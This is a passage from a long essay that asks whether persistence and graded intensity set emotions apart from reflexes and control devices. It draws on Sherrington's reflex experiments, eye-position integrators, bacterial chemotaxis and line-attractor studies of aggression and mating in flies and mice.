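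| Cruise control during windup | Throttle | Speed below the set speed | Yes | No, it is already fully open |
| Leaky integrator | Stored quantity | Pulses | Yes, for a time that depends on τ | Yes |
| Perfect integrator | Stored quantity | Pulses | Yes, indefinitely | Yes |
| Thermostat with two thresholds | Heater on or off | Temperature below 19 degrees | Yes, until the room reaches 21 degrees | No |
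| Thermostat with two thresholds | Total running time | Blast of cold air | Not applicable to a total | Yes |
| Warmed stone | Temperature | Sunshine | Yes | Yes |
| Struck bell | Loudness | Blow | Yes | Yes |

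## Reflexes, eye movements and bacteria that also persist and scale

A defender of persistence and graded intensity could concede that these criteria don't exclude warm stones or heating controllers, since researchers who study mice are unlikely to confuse them with such objects. The defender could then claim only that, within an animal, the two properties distinguish emotions from reflexes. Anderson and Adolphs proposed the properties with that contrast in mind.

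The narrower claim matters more now that Adolphs has conceded that emotions inherited two other features on the list, valence and priority, from reflexes. A response has priority if it takes over from whatever else the animal is doing, as happens when someone flees a charging tiger or pulls a hand off a hot stove. Valence gives behaviour a direction, towards or away from something, and a reflex can have that too, since the hand moves away from the stove. That leaves persistence, scalability and generalisation to distinguish emotions from reflexes. Adolphs's standard example of a reflex is the knee jerk. He holds that reflexes in general are all-or-none, but physiologists had evidence against this more than a century ago.

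### Sherrington's spinal reflexes

The English physiologist Charles Sherrington studied reflexes in dogs after cutting through the spinal cord so that the brain could no longer influence the hind legs. A painful or electrical stimulus to the foot still made the dog draw up its leg at the hip, knee and ankle, a response called the flexion reflex.

Sherrington made the same knee muscles contract in two ways. When he briefly stimulated their motor nerve, they usually relaxed within 0.15 seconds of the end of the stimulus. When he made them contract by reflex, with a similarly brief stimulus, the contraction often continued for 5 seconds. He called this continuation "after-discharge". Since the muscles were the same, the spinal cord had to be prolonging the contraction.

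The after-discharge was also graded. In one series Sherrington gave the skin ten shocks in half a second and measured each reflex by the area under its recorded trace. As he raised the setting of the stimulating coil from 30 to 85, the total area grew from 12 to 176, and the part after the shocks ended grew from 9 to 158. Nine shocks also produced three times as much after-discharge as three of the same strength. In the crossed extension reflex, in which a stimulus to one hind leg straightens the other, the after-discharge could take 10 or 15 seconds to fade. That is within the "seconds to minutes" that Adolphs and Andler give for emotions.

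The scratch reflex is evidence that a state can persist without showing in behaviour. A dog with a cut spinal cord will scratch if someone rubs or tickles the skin behind its shoulder, but Sherrington could not produce scratching with a single electric shock. Weak shocks in quick succession did produce it, in one case only at the fortieth repetition, nearly four seconds after the first. A single shock that caused no movement still made another shock more effective 1.4 seconds later. The leg was motionless between the shocks, so the first must have left a change somewhere in the reflex pathway. The scratching was also graded. By adjusting the strength of the shocks in a dozen steps, Sherrington could get a dozen different sizes of scratch, though the rhythm hardly changed.

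*Turtle Flexion Reflex Motor Patterns Show Windup* describes a similar effect with light touch, a more natural stimulus than electric shocks, which might exaggerate these effects. The experimenters pressed a fine filament against the skin of the hind leg every 3 seconds, with a force of 2 or 4 grams, and the reflex became stronger over the series. In further tests with electrical stimuli, it still grew at intervals of 5 seconds but not 10. A leaky integrator with a time constant of about 3 seconds would behave this way, because it would retain 37% of its level after 3 seconds, 19% after 5 and 4% after 10. Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues took the greater effect of a second round of taps as evidence of a scalable state in flies, and by that standard the turtle's flexion reflex has one too.

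Sherrington already knew of the idea that reflexes are all-or-none. The psychologist Wilhelm Wundt had compared them to the heartbeat, which occurs fully or not at all, and others had found almost no grading in the reflexes of cooled frogs. Sherrington concluded that reflexes differ greatly in this respect. He thought a stronger stimulus produces a stronger contraction partly by activating more motor neurons. But a stronger stimulus of the same length could also make the flexion reflex last ten times as long, which he didn't think extra neurons could explain. In any case, the number of neurons active at a given moment is a graded state of one spinal cord, so a graded contraction isn't only an average across separate animals, like the average distance run by the ten flies. Reflexes can also relax muscles, and in his Nobel lecture, published in the Nobel Prize's *Sir Charles Sherrington*, he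 described this relaxation as equally open to grading.

The knee jerk is a stretch reflex, which makes a muscle contract when it is stretched. A greater stretch produces a stronger contraction. This helps an animal stand, because gravity bends its legs and so stretches the muscles that straighten them. Physiologists have compared the reflex to a negative-feedback device that holds the muscle's length constant, which makes it close to proportional control. The knee jerk is brief partly because the doctor's hammer stretches the thigh muscle only for an instant. Within limits, a harder tap produces a bigger kick.

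### Motor neurons that stay on

Some of the persistence arises in the motor neurons themselves. *Trpm5 channels encode bistability of spinal motoneurons and ensure motor control* describes how a motor neuron can start firing after a brief excitation and continue without further input until something inhibits it. The excitation leaves the cell's voltage raised, and a large enough rise forms a plateau that sustains the firing. Researchers have recorded self-sustained firing in awake animals and in people, so it is not limited to damaged spinal cords.

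Its function in the body is less certain. According to *Afterdischarges of Spinal Interneurons Following a Brief High-Frequency Stimulation of Ia Afferents*, it lets muscles hold a posture without a continuous command. *Developmental mechanisms contributing to non‐linear firing dynamics in spinal motoneurons* (Sharples and Miles, 2026) reports a finding that is at least consistent with this. In young mice, the firing properties that let motor neurons sustain their output became stronger once the animals could bear their own weight, but only in fast motor neurons.

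A motor neuron with two stable firing states resembles the thermostat with two thresholds, whose output persists but is not graded. Persistence also depends on the condition of the spinal cord. *Spatiotemporal correlation of spinal network dynamics underlying spasms in chronic spinalized mice* reports that motor neurons from mice with a fresh spinal cut stopped firing when the stimulation ended, while some from mice with an old injury kept firing for a long time. A long after-discharge in an injured animal may therefore be partly a symptom of the injury, so the longest durations in Sherrington's dogs call for caution. The turtle result is not affected in the same way, because the evidence there is a response that grows from one touch to the next.

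### Escapes that fit the description

Adolphs's description fits some behaviour very well. Crayfish and squid escape using command neurons, which are single cells or small groups of cells that trigger an entire movement. Goldfish Mauthner cells work similarly. Destroying these neurons abolishes the escape, and stimulating them produces it. Adolphs describes these circuits as generally either on or off and brief in their effects. They also stay closely tied to the stimulus that triggers them.

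Sherrington found a spinal reflex of the same sort. When he pushed a fingertip between the pads of a dog's hind foot, the leg straightened forcefully for about a fifth of a second. He could not find a way to vary the strength of this "extensor thrust", which seemed to occur fully or not at all. For almost a second afterwards, he could hardly produce it again. He thought the reflex helped to propel the dog at each step. A brief, fixed push followed by a pause would suit that purpose, since the leg has to swing forward before it pushes again.

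Persistence and graded intensity can thus distinguish fear from a crayfish's escape or a dog's extensor thrust, but not from all reflexes, because the flexion and scratch reflexes have both properties. Requiring a longer duration, say a minute instead of fifteen seconds, would make the difference one of degree, and the next example lasts about a minute.

### How the brain holds the eyes still

A reader's eyes jump from one word to another and stay almost still in between. Each jump, or saccade, begins with a short burst of nerve activity that determines how fast the eye moves. When the burst ends, the tissues around the eye tend to pull it back towards the centre. To keep it in place, the brain must send the muscles a steady signal that matches the eye's new position.

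The brain obtains this signal by adding up the velocity command over time. A command of 400 degrees a second that lasts a twentieth of a second adds 20 degrees to the total. If a command half as strong follows in the same direction for the same length of time, the total rises to 30 degrees and stays there until another command changes it. As *The performance of mind* recounts, researchers first proposed such an integrator because they had found both a velocity signal and a position signal in the neurons that drive the eye muscles. About two decades later, others located it in the brainstem.

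Okamura, Baker and Hirata (2011), in *Monocular eye position specificity in the oculomotor neural integrator*, point out that the integrator maintains the eye's position in the dark. The eye therefore stays in place without continued visual input, whereas a proportional controller heating a room keeps up its output only while the room is cold. They also distinguish a perfect integrator from a leaky one, which lets the eye drift back towards the centre, and an unstable one, which lets it drift outwards.

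The human integrator leaks only slowly. In *Fixational eye drift adapts to the history of eye positions*, experimenters measured how fast volunteers' eyes drifted after they had looked far to one side for a prolonged period. The speed increased by 0.014 to 0.017 degrees a second for each degree of eye position, giving time constants of roughly 71 and 59 seconds. With a time constant of 60 seconds, an eye turned 20 degrees to the right would still be about 17 degrees to the right ten seconds later. Before the sideways gaze, the speed had increased less with each degree, so the usual time constant would be longer still. But the volunteers were looking at targets, and vision may have helped to steady their eyes.

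Single neurons are far too leaky to do this alone. In the model described in *A geometric method for eigenvalue problems with low-rank perturbations*, a neuron's response to a brief input decays with a time constant of about 5 milliseconds. The physicist and neuroscientist Sebastian Seung proposed in 1996 that feedback among the neurons makes up the difference. If τ is the time constant of one neuron and the feedback replaces a fraction w of what leaks away, the time constant of the whole network is:

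τ / (1 − w)

To lengthen the time constant from 5 milliseconds to 20 seconds, w has to be 0.99975. If w is 1% lower, the time constant falls to about half a second. If w rises above 1, activity grows without any input and the eye drifts to one side.

The activity of such a network consists of each neuron's firing rate. Most changes to these rates die away quickly, but a change in which they all rise or fall together in fixed proportions hardly decays. How far the rates have shifted in this way corresponds to the angle of the eye. The possible resting states therefore form a line, which is why Seung's network is called a line attractor.

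A model that needs such precise feedback is fragile. In a simulated version with 15 neurons, losing one neuron cuts the time constant from about 20 seconds to about 1 second. The feedback could be less precise if the components were slower. *The performance of mind* reports that one type of synapse in this network lengthens the time constants of synaptic currents a hundredfold. With a component time constant of 500 milliseconds instead of 5, w would need to be only 0.975.

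Animals also seem to adjust the feedback through experience. *Plasticity and tuning by visual feedback of the stability* describes experiments in which goldfish saw a display that moved as if their integrator were unstable. Over tens of minutes to hours, the integrator compensated by becoming leakier, and its time constant could fall more than a hundredfold, to less than a second. Normal vision gradually restored it.

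Even in this well-studied network, a persistent and graded signal is not enough to identify the mechanism. Gonçalves, Arrenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator*, show that many line-attractor models, with different balances of excitation and inhibition, can explain a large set of the observations. They used light to disturb zebrafish neurons directly because ordinary eye movements were not enough to distinguish between the models.

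Looking at a word is voluntary, but the integrator also serves the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which turns the eyes left when the head turns right. The balance organs of the inner ear signal how fast the head is turning, and the integrator converts that signal into a position for the eyes to hold after the head has stopped. A textbook reflex therefore relies on a stored value that can vary continuously and last for many seconds. The integrator and the circuits for scratching and flexion are all in the central nervous system, so the part of Anderson and Adolphs's definition that excludes a warm stone doesn't exclude them.

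### A chemical record in bacteria

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* has no nervous system, but it contains an integral controller. It swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. When it meets a rising concentration of food, it tumbles less, so it tends to keep going. If the concentration then stays constant, the rate of tumbling returns to its old level.

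The cell makes this correction by chemically modifying its receptors. One enzyme attaches small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to them, and another enzyme removes the tags. Food makes the receptors less active, and extra tags make them more active again. A much simplified version needs two equations:

a = m − c

dm/dt = −a/τ

Here c is the effect of the food, m is the effect of the tags and a is the receptors' activity, all measured from their resting levels. If c rises from 0 to 1, a immediately drops to −1 and the cell tumbles less. The tags then accumulate until m is 1 and a is back at 0. If the food disappears, a jumps to 1, the cell tumbles more than usual, and m declines with the time constant τ. If τ were a minute, m would still be 0.37 a minute after the food had gone. In real cells the tags change over seconds to minutes, the same duration that Adolphs and Andler specify for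 emotions.

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, proved that the leading model of this system contains integral control. They used this to explain why the rate of tumbling returns so exactly to its old level even when the amounts of the proteins involved change dramatically. As in the heated room, m can stop changing only when a is zero, whatever the other quantities are. They argue that any system that adapts this precisely and reliably must contain some form of integral control.

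Molecules tend to disappear faster when there are more of them, so a chemical store would normally leak, which would spoil the result. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* describes how a cell can avoid this. If the enzyme that breaks down a molecule is already working at full capacity, it removes the same amount each minute however much of the molecule there is. The amount of the molecule can then follow the accumulated error without leaking.

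The bacterium's response is graded, but it depends on relative change. According to *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology*, it follows the logarithm of the concentration, so an increase from 10 to 20 units has about the same effect as one from 100 to 200. Someone who watched only the tumbling would see a graded response fade while the food was still present, and would probably conclude that nothing in the cell persisted. They would see evidence of the record in the receptors only when the food was removed and the cell tumbled more than usual.

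### Startle, hunger and hunting fish

Startle is harder to classify than any of these, because some researchers have counted it as an emotion and others as a reflex. For *Is the Startle Reaction an Emotion?* (1985), Ekman, Wallace Friesen and Ronald Simons fired a blank pistol near volunteers and filmed their faces and bodies. Some shots came without warning and others at a time the volunteers knew in advance. The volunteers also tried to suppress the reaction, and to fake it without a shot.

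The startle reaction to the shot was extremely fast and much the same in everyone. Knowing when the shot would come made the reaction weaker, but nobody could suppress it completely or fake it with the right timing. The three researchers thought these features made startle more like a reflex than an emotion. They could not have excluded it as all-or-none, because its intensity varied. Darwin's startled horse is even a standard example of scalability.

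Adolphs could have excluded startle for being brief, but he objects only to its lack of differentiation. He excludes hunger, thirst and pain because they are not about something in the surroundings. Hunger and thirst come in degrees. It is less clear that they persist in the strict sense, since the lack of food or water that causes them usually lasts as long as they do, but Adolphs does not give this as a reason to exclude them.

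Larval zebrafish hunt single-celled animals in a coordinated pursuit that, as Adolphs acknowledges, persists as an emotion does. The fish probably also accumulate evidence about their prey until the total reaches a threshold, which would require an internal quantity that can take many levels. Adolphs still doesn't count the hunting as an emotion, because the circuit responds to a few specific visual cues and can't form a representation that covers many kinds of stimulus. He doubts the brain's reward system for the opposite reason. Its effects on behaviour are so diverse that he would rather call it a general system for motivation.

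Of the states he places outside emotion, only the escape responses driven by command neurons clearly lack both persistence and grading, and he adds that they don't combine many inputs and outputs. He excludes hunger, thirst, startle and the hunting fish for reasons other than a lack of persistence or grading.

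## Integrators in brain circuits for aggression, mating and defence

Biologists who study emotion-like states in animals have modelled several of these states as leaky integrators, which they fitted to the behaviour of frightened, courting and fighting flies. They have also found signals in the mouse brain that add up their input over a minute or more. Sceptics are therefore not the only people who compare these states with control devices. Most of the evidence comes from the laboratory of David Anderson, who wrote the 2014 list of emotion primitives with Adolphs.

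### Flies under a passing shadow

Gibson and colleagues (2015), in *Behavioral Responses to a Repetitive Visual Threat Stimulus Express a Persistent State*, repeatedly passed a shadow over flies in a closed arena, as a predator overhead might. With repetition the flies walked faster and hopped more, and occasionally they froze. The increases were graded and outlasted the shadows. The shadows also drove flies off a patch of food, and the flies did not return immediately after the shadows stopped. The more shadows it had taken to disperse them, the longer they stayed away.

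The flies' delay in returning to the food is better evidence of an internal state than their running. During the delay, the shadow is gone and the food is still there, so something inside the flies must be keeping them away. Gibson and colleagues modelled this state as a leaky integrator of exposure to the shadow. The same mechanism made the imaginary fly run for longer after five puffs of air than after one.

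In Caltech's *Do Fruit Flies Have Emotions?*, Anderson describes the flies' response as richer than a "robotic-like avoidance reflex". It is richer than a response that ends with its stimulus, but a robot with a single leaky integrator would also take longer to return to its food after ten shadows than after two. William Gibson, the study's first author, told Caltech that the work could not settle whether flies have feelings.

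### Finding and erasing the store in a fly

A leaky integrator that fits an animal's behaviour doesn't show where in the animal the integration happens. Jung, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons that function within an integrator to promote a persistent behavioral state*, looked for the neurons responsible in male flies. They started from the P1 neurons, which respond to the scent of females and control courtship. Briefly activating these neurons with light makes a solitary male extend a wing and "sing", and he continues for minutes after the light goes off. The P1 neurons fall quiet within tens of seconds, so other neurons must sustain the singing.

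The team recorded from about 190 neurons per fly and found a small group, called pCd, with much longer responses. After P1 stimulation, pCd activity decayed with a time constant of about 83 seconds, compared with about 15 seconds in P1. Repeated P1 stimulation raised pCd activity in steps.

Neurons with long-lasting activity may store a signal or only relay one stored elsewhere. Jung and colleagues tested this by briefly silencing neurons, which should cause a lasting loss of activity only if those neurons help store the signal. They stimulated P1 for 5 seconds, waited 25 seconds and then silenced the pCd neurons for about 10 seconds. Activity in pCd fell by about 68% and did not recover. When they did the same to a nearby group of neurons that also had long-lasting activity, that group's activity quickly returned to the level it would have had without the interruption. These results suggest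 that pCd helps store the signal and that the nearby group only relays it. The pCd neurons cannot store it alone, because when the team stimulated them directly, their activity decayed within seconds and did not build up.

Silencing pCd also changed the flies' behaviour. Males lunged more at another male after spending five minutes with a female. Briefly silencing pCd during the encounter with the other male abolished this increase, but silencing P1 did not. In longer tests, normal males courted a dead female at a fairly constant rate for 15 minutes, while males with silenced pCd neurons courted less and less. Normal males fought more intensely over time, but the fights of silenced males began normally and never escalated.

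Fading courtship and flat aggression look like two different defects. Jung and colleagues explained both with one leaky integrator, which can be written as:

dx/dt = R − Tx

Here x is the level of the integrator, R is the rate at which the other fly's cues fill it and T is the rate at which it leaks. The level settles where filling and leaking balance, at R/T. Suppose, using invented numbers, that R is 0.4 and T is 0.1 per minute, so the level settles at 4. Courtship that starts at 4 stays there, while aggression that starts at 1 rises to 2.2 in five minutes. If T increases to 0.4, the level settles at 1. Courtship now falls from 4 to 1.4 in five minutes, and aggression stays at 1. The team fitted the data for both behaviours by giving silenced flies a larger leak than normal flies and changing nothing else.

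### A slow signal in the mouse hypothalamus

Much of the research in mice concerns a small region called the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus (VMHvl). Activating certain neurons there with light makes a male mouse attack, and silencing them stops the attack. Few of these neurons are active mainly during attacks, however. Most respond to another male throughout an encounter, whatever the mouse itself is doing.

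Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, suspected that the joint activity of many neurons carried the information. They reanalysed recordings from six male mice. A miniature microscope on each mouse's head had filmed neurons that glow when active while an intruder was in the mouse's cage. The team fitted a model to each mouse's recording without using any data on what the mouse was doing.

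The model first compresses the activity of all the recorded neurons into seven or eight variables, called dimensions. It then divides the recording into three or four types of period. Within each type, a fixed rule predicts the dimensions a moment later from their present values:

x(t + Δt) = A x(t) + b + input

Here x(t) lists the values of the dimensions at time t, A is a table of numbers that describes how the dimensions influence themselves and one another, and b is a constant. The input depends on the intruder's distance and on whether the resident was facing him. The fitted A determines how quickly activity fades along each dimension. If a dimension keeps a fraction λ of its value at each step of length Δt, its time constant is −Δt/ln λ. With ten steps a second, the time constant is about 10 seconds for a dimension that keeps 99% of its value and about 100 seconds for one that keeps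 99.9%.

During the kind of period when most attacks occurred, activity along one dimension decayed far more slowly than along the others. Nair and colleagues give its time constant as above 50 seconds in their summary and above 100 seconds in their detailed analysis. They call it the integration dimension because a variable that decays this slowly approximately adds up its input over time. About a fifth of the neurons contributed to it.

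The team compared this dimension with the behaviour only after fitting the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average level was 0.30 while the mouse sniffed the intruder, 0.66 while he mounted him, which is a mild form of aggression between males, and 0.82 while he attacked. A single threshold on the level separated attack from sniffing well, with an F1 score of 0.89, and attack from mounting less well, with a score of 0.74. The F1 score reflects both misses and false alarms, and a perfect result is 1. No other dimension distinguished aggression from sniffing better than chance.

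The level also stayed up between bouts of attack. A bout lasted about 5 seconds on average, but attacks clustered in periods of about 80 seconds. From the level alone, the team could tell a pause between attacks from a pause between bouts of sniffing, although the two looked the same to a human observer. When the team removed the intruder, the level declined over tens of seconds. Anderson and Adolphs wanted to find this kind of hidden, persistent state.

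### Persistence and intensity in one structure

Nair and colleagues plotted how activity in the fitted model would change from each possible starting pattern and found a narrow region where it would hardly change. They describe this region as an approximate line attractor and picture it as a gully. A ball pushed up the side rolls back down, but a ball pushed along the nearly level floor stays near its new position. In the mice, position along the floor corresponded to how far the aggression had escalated. The arrival of a second intruder pushed the activity up the side, and it then returned to nearly the same place on the floor.

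A line attractor would account for both persistence and graded intensity. It has many resting positions, so the state can take many levels, and the state lasts because it moves slowly between them. Anderson and Adolphs had suspected that the two properties might have a single source, and in these circuits they seem to.

Some of the evidence for the attractor is weaker than it sounds. Nair and colleagues measure it with a "line attractor score", which is the base-2 logarithm of the longest time constant divided by the second longest. A score of 1 means that the longest is twice the second longest, and a score of 2 means four times. They take a score above zero in all six mice as a sign of a line attractor, but the score can't be negative, and it is zero only if the two time constants are equal. The score also doesn't depend on how long the time constants are, only on their ratio, so 4 seconds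 and 1 second give the same score as 400 and 100. The meetings between males lasted about five minutes on average, which is short for estimating a time constant of 100 seconds or more.

A comparison with the medial preoptic area, another region near the base of the brain, is more convincing. Activating some of its neurons makes male mice mount. Nair and colleagues applied the same model to recordings from this area and found no slow dimension during mating or fights, with scores close to zero. Many of the area's neurons were active during only one act. During mating the activity went round a loop, passing about 19 degrees at sniffing, 80 at mounting and 132 at intromission (penetration). The model therefore doesn't find a slow dimension in every recording, and not every region involved in fighting or mating needs to have one.

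The VMHvl had a slow dimension during both mating and fighting, but the neurons that contributed most to each overlapped by only about 8%. Nair and colleagues suggest that the VMHvl may represent how strongly the mouse is motivated, while the preoptic area may represent which action he takes.

The time constant also varied between individuals. In a larger sample of 14 mice, those with a longer time constant spent more of their time attacking, and a linear fit accounted for 77% of the variation. A slower leak could make a mouse more aggressive, or attacking more could keep the signal up for longer, which would make the leak appear slower in a model fitted to the recording.

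### Pushing the signal with light

Nair and colleagues acknowledged that a model fitted to recordings can't show where the slow signal arises. The VMHvl might just be following a slow signal from elsewhere in the brain, as a proportional controller's output follows the temperature of a slowly warming room. To rule this out, experimenters would have to change the VMHvl's activity directly and check whether it stayed at the new level.

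The technique for activating chosen neurons one by one requires holding the mouse's head still, so the mouse can't fight. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, therefore had mice watch a fight through a perforated panel. Watching another mouse attack an intruder produced a slow dimension similar to the one seen during fighting. In freely moving mice that had both fought and watched, about 70% of the neurons contributing to this dimension were the same in both cases.

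After the fighting mice had gone, the team picked five neurons that contributed strongly to the slow dimension and activated them with 2-second pulses of light, 20 seconds apart. Activity along the slow dimension rose with each pulse and declined too slowly to return to its starting level before the next, so it climbed in steps. Stronger light produced more activity. The signal was therefore graded by both the number and the strength of the pulses. It also persisted after the light went off, which a lingering scent or pain cannot explain because the experimenters controlled when the input ended.

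The climb stopped after the third pulse, earlier than a simple leaky integrator would have levelled off. With a time constant of 100 seconds, such an integrator would keep 82% of its level between pulses, so pulses of size 1 would raise it to 1.00, 1.82, 2.49 and 3.04, and further pulses would bring it towards 5.5. Vinograd and colleagues infer that the attractor has a limited length, unlike the cruise control's integral term, which had no such limit.

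The team then activated five neurons that contributed to a faster dimension. The response to each pulse died away before the next, so the responses did not accumulate. When the team moved the activity up the line before activating the fast neurons, the activity jumped off the line and returned to its new position, not its original one. This would be expected of a line attractor, which should hold activity at any position along it. Activating randomly chosen neurons had no effect on either dimension.

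These results are strong evidence for an integrator in or closely connected with the VMHvl. They are weaker evidence about emotion, even though the title calls the state "affective". Driving the slow neurons produced no overt change in the mice's behaviour. That isn't surprising, since the mice had their heads fixed and nothing to attack, and the neurons were about as active as they had been while the mice watched a fight. But the experiment did not test whether the mice had become readier to attack, for instance by introducing an intruder soon after the pulses. It is also unclear whether a mouse watching a fight is itself in an aggressive state or is registering another mouse's aggression.

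### How neurons could hold a signal for minutes

When Vinograd and colleagues activated a single slow-dimension neuron, activity also rose in other slow-dimension neurons, including some more than 50 micrometres away, but hardly rose in the fast ones. In about 36% of the slow-to-slow pairs tested, the influence was stronger than in any slow-to-fast pair measured. The slow neurons thus seem to excite one another selectively, directly or through other cells. Across eight mice, the strength of this influence after the third pulse accounted for 87% of the variation in how slowly the signal had faded after the fight, but it did not predict how quickly the signal had risen. The rise may depend more on input from outside the region.

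This kind of feedback also explains how the brain holds the eyes still, but the team's simulations suggest that the hypothalamus uses much slower connections. Ordinary excitatory synapses, which act within about a tenth of a second, could not hold the signal long enough at the measured density of connections. The signal could last long enough if the connections acted over about 20 seconds and inhibition limited the excitation.

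As in Seung's eye-movement network, the feedback can be less precise when the components are slower. Seung's formula, which is much simpler than the simulations, shows this for a network with a time constant of 100 seconds. If its components have a time constant of 0.1 seconds, feedback must replace 99.9% of the leak, and making the feedback 1% weaker would reduce the network's time constant to about 9 seconds. With components of 20 seconds, feedback must replace only 80% of the leak, and the same 1% reduction would leave the network's time constant at about 96 seconds.

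Neuropeptides, the slow-acting messenger chemicals that Adolphs mentions, are obvious candidates for the slow signal. Vinograd and colleagues cite a 2024 companion study by Mountoufaris and colleagues, which found that both the line attractor and aggression depend on receptors for oxytocin, vasopressin or both in these neurons. This finding links the slow signal to the behaviour through intervention, not just correlation. But the receptors may also do other things in the same neurons, so the drop in aggression may not result from the loss of persistence.

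### A line attractor that comes and goes with hormones

*Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* (Liu, Nair and colleagues, 2024) applied the same kind of model to female mice during mating. In 15 females, the slowest dimension had an average time constant of about 111 seconds, and the next slowest about 25 seconds. Activity along the slowest dimension rose over successive bouts of mating. A separate model, in which the male's sniffing, mounting and intromission each increased this activity, reproduced the rise closely.

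Mice pause during mating, for about 14 seconds on average. The level in the female's brain was as high during the pauses as during the bouts before them. To test longer pauses, Liu and colleagues activated neurons that put the male into a defensive state, which stopped him courting for one to five minutes. The female's level stayed raised for minutes. The male was still in the cage, so his scent could have contributed, but neurons in the female stayed active for less time when the male was behind a perforated barrier than when the two could interact.

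The level peaked just before ejaculation and dropped immediately afterwards. A passive leak cannot explain the drop, because an integrator with a time constant of 111 seconds would still hold more than 90% of its level after 10 seconds. Something must actively reset or oppose the signal, or the network's dynamics must change. The integral term in the heating controller also came down only when an opposite error cancelled it.

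The attractor was also absent on days when females were unreceptive to males. Female mice are receptive for only part of their four- to five-day cycle, and Liu and colleagues recorded from the same neurons in four females throughout the cycle. The line attractor score averaged 1.9 on receptive days, meaning that activity along the slowest dimension lasted nearly four times as long as activity along the next. On unreceptive days the score averaged 0.05, meaning that the two were almost equal. Males mounted on unreceptive days too, but neural activity did not build up with their contact. Removing the ovaries abolished the attractor, and injecting hormones restored it.

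Across 50 trials, the signal's total over the encounter accounted for 62% of the variation in how much of the time the female accepted the male. The average activity of all the recorded neurons showed no such relation. In some trials the male achieved a good deal of intromission with a female who was not very receptive, and the signal hardly rose. A counter of physical contacts would have risen in those trials. If this is an integrator, the animal's condition determines how much the inputs add to the signal, or whether they accumulate at all.

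Liu and colleagues equate the attractor's stability with persistence and the rise along it with scalability, both criteria for emotion. They suggest that the rising level represents the female's sexual arousal.

### Defence in mice and eye puffs in people

A region next to the VMHvl is active when a mouse meets a predator. Kennedy, Kunwar and colleagues (2020) recorded from it while mice encountered a rat or heard the sound of one, and the activity lasted after the threat had gone. Which neurons stayed active depended partly on the threat. According to Caltech's account of the study, the team simulated networks that had a feedback loop, released slow-acting chemicals, or did both. Only the networks with both features reproduced the lasting activity while preserving the identity of the threat.

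A single line attractor like the one found in the VMHvl stores only one number, so it cannot represent both how strong a threat was and whether it was a rat or a noise. The lasting activity in the defensive region must therefore be more complicated, and is less obviously a single state of fear.

Graded intensity could also come from a shifting balance between types of neuron, rather than from a single rising signal. In a 2026 mouse study described by Tulane University, inhibiting one type of neuron reduced escape jumping, while activating another shifted the animals from flight towards freezing. The university presents this as evidence that the brain adjusts fear along a continuum. The balance between the two types may well shift continuously with the level of threat, but separate circuits for separate defences could also explain the results.

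Evidence from people is scarcer, because researchers can seldom record from inside a human brain. Kauvar and colleagues (2025, *Science*) recorded from hospital patients who already had electrodes in place, and compared them with mice. Both received unpleasant but harmless puffs of air to the eye. A fast signal spread through the brain, followed by slower activity that lasted longer. The drug ketamine reduced the slow activity and the emotional response to the puffs, while largely sparing the fast signal. As with the neuropeptide receptors, other effects of the drug may have mattered. Still, the result suggests that lasting activity contributes to an emotional response in people too. It doesn't show that this activity is an integrator, which would require evidence that the effects of successive puffs add up.

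### Integration as a mechanism of emotion

If aggression and sexual arousal depend on integrators, the experiments better support the conclusion that integration makes some emotions last and vary in intensity, but isn't what makes them emotions. They give less support to the conclusion that a heating controller is closer to having emotions than it seemed.

The VMHvl has one line attractor for fighting and another for mating. Both have a single slow dimension, a trough in the energy landscape, and a level of activity that rises from sniffing to the final act. Someone who saw only the two troughs could not tell which belonged to aggression. The attractors differ in which animals and events drive the activity and in what the mouse then does. Adolphs and Andler made the same point with sunburn. It also applies to the eye-position integrator, a line attractor that holds the angle of the eyes and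 that nobody considers an emotion.

Nair and colleagues consider the possibility that the slow signal in the VMHvl accumulates evidence for a decision, such as whether to go from sniffing to mounting or from mounting to attack, with a different threshold for each step. They regard this as compatible with an aggressive state, since one signal could serve both functions. But an animal can accumulate evidence for a decision without any emotion, as zebrafish probably do when hunting. The signal's slow decline after the intruder has gone is some evidence for a lasting state, because there is no longer a decision to make about him. It isn't conclusive, since an accumulator that nothing resets will also hold its total after the decision.

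Integration may be necessary for emotion even if it is not sufficient. The neuropeptide result, the unreceptive females and the effect of ketamine all suggest this, since in each case less persistence went with less of the emotional behaviour. But male flies with silenced pCd neurons still courted and fought, and they started about as vigorously as other males, although their behaviour no longer built up or carried over. If persistence is necessary for emotion, their first lunges expressed less emotion than the equally vigorous first lunges of normal flies, or none. If it is not necessary, the pCd neurons prolong an aggressive state but do not produce it. The experiments can't decide between these descriptions, because they differ only in what counts as the emotion.

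For the same reason, finding line attractors can't confirm that persistence and graded intensity were the right criteria. The researchers looked for a slow, rising signal because they already regarded persistence and scalability as features of aggressive or affective states, and they call what they found such a state partly because it has these features. Other experiments, cited by Nair and colleagues, provide a better reason to call it motivational. In these, researchers trained animals to perform a task for the chance to fight and found that VMHvl neurons were involved. An animal's willingness to work for a chance to attack is evidence about what it wants, however long the neurons stay active.

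## Theories and machines that treat affect as a control signal

Some researchers think that affect, a general word for emotions, moods and feelings of pleasure or displeasure, is a signal in a controller, so the resemblance between emotions and controllers doesn't trouble them. They disagree about which signal it is. Candidates include the error, the speed at which the error shrinks, and a total that builds up over time, which is the only one of the three that persists by itself after its cause is gone.

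### Affect as error

The most direct proposal is Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel*, a series of blog posts about psychology. Its simplest example is thirst. The brain monitors the blood's concentration, which in humans has a target of about 280 to 295 milliosmoles per kilogram. When the blood is too concentrated, the animal becomes thirsty and drinks. The series identifies the error in such a loop as the quantity that successful behaviour reduces to zero. Drinking returns the concentration to its target and reduces thirst to zero, so thirst is the error. Fear is likewise the difference between the danger an animal perceives and the danger it will accept.

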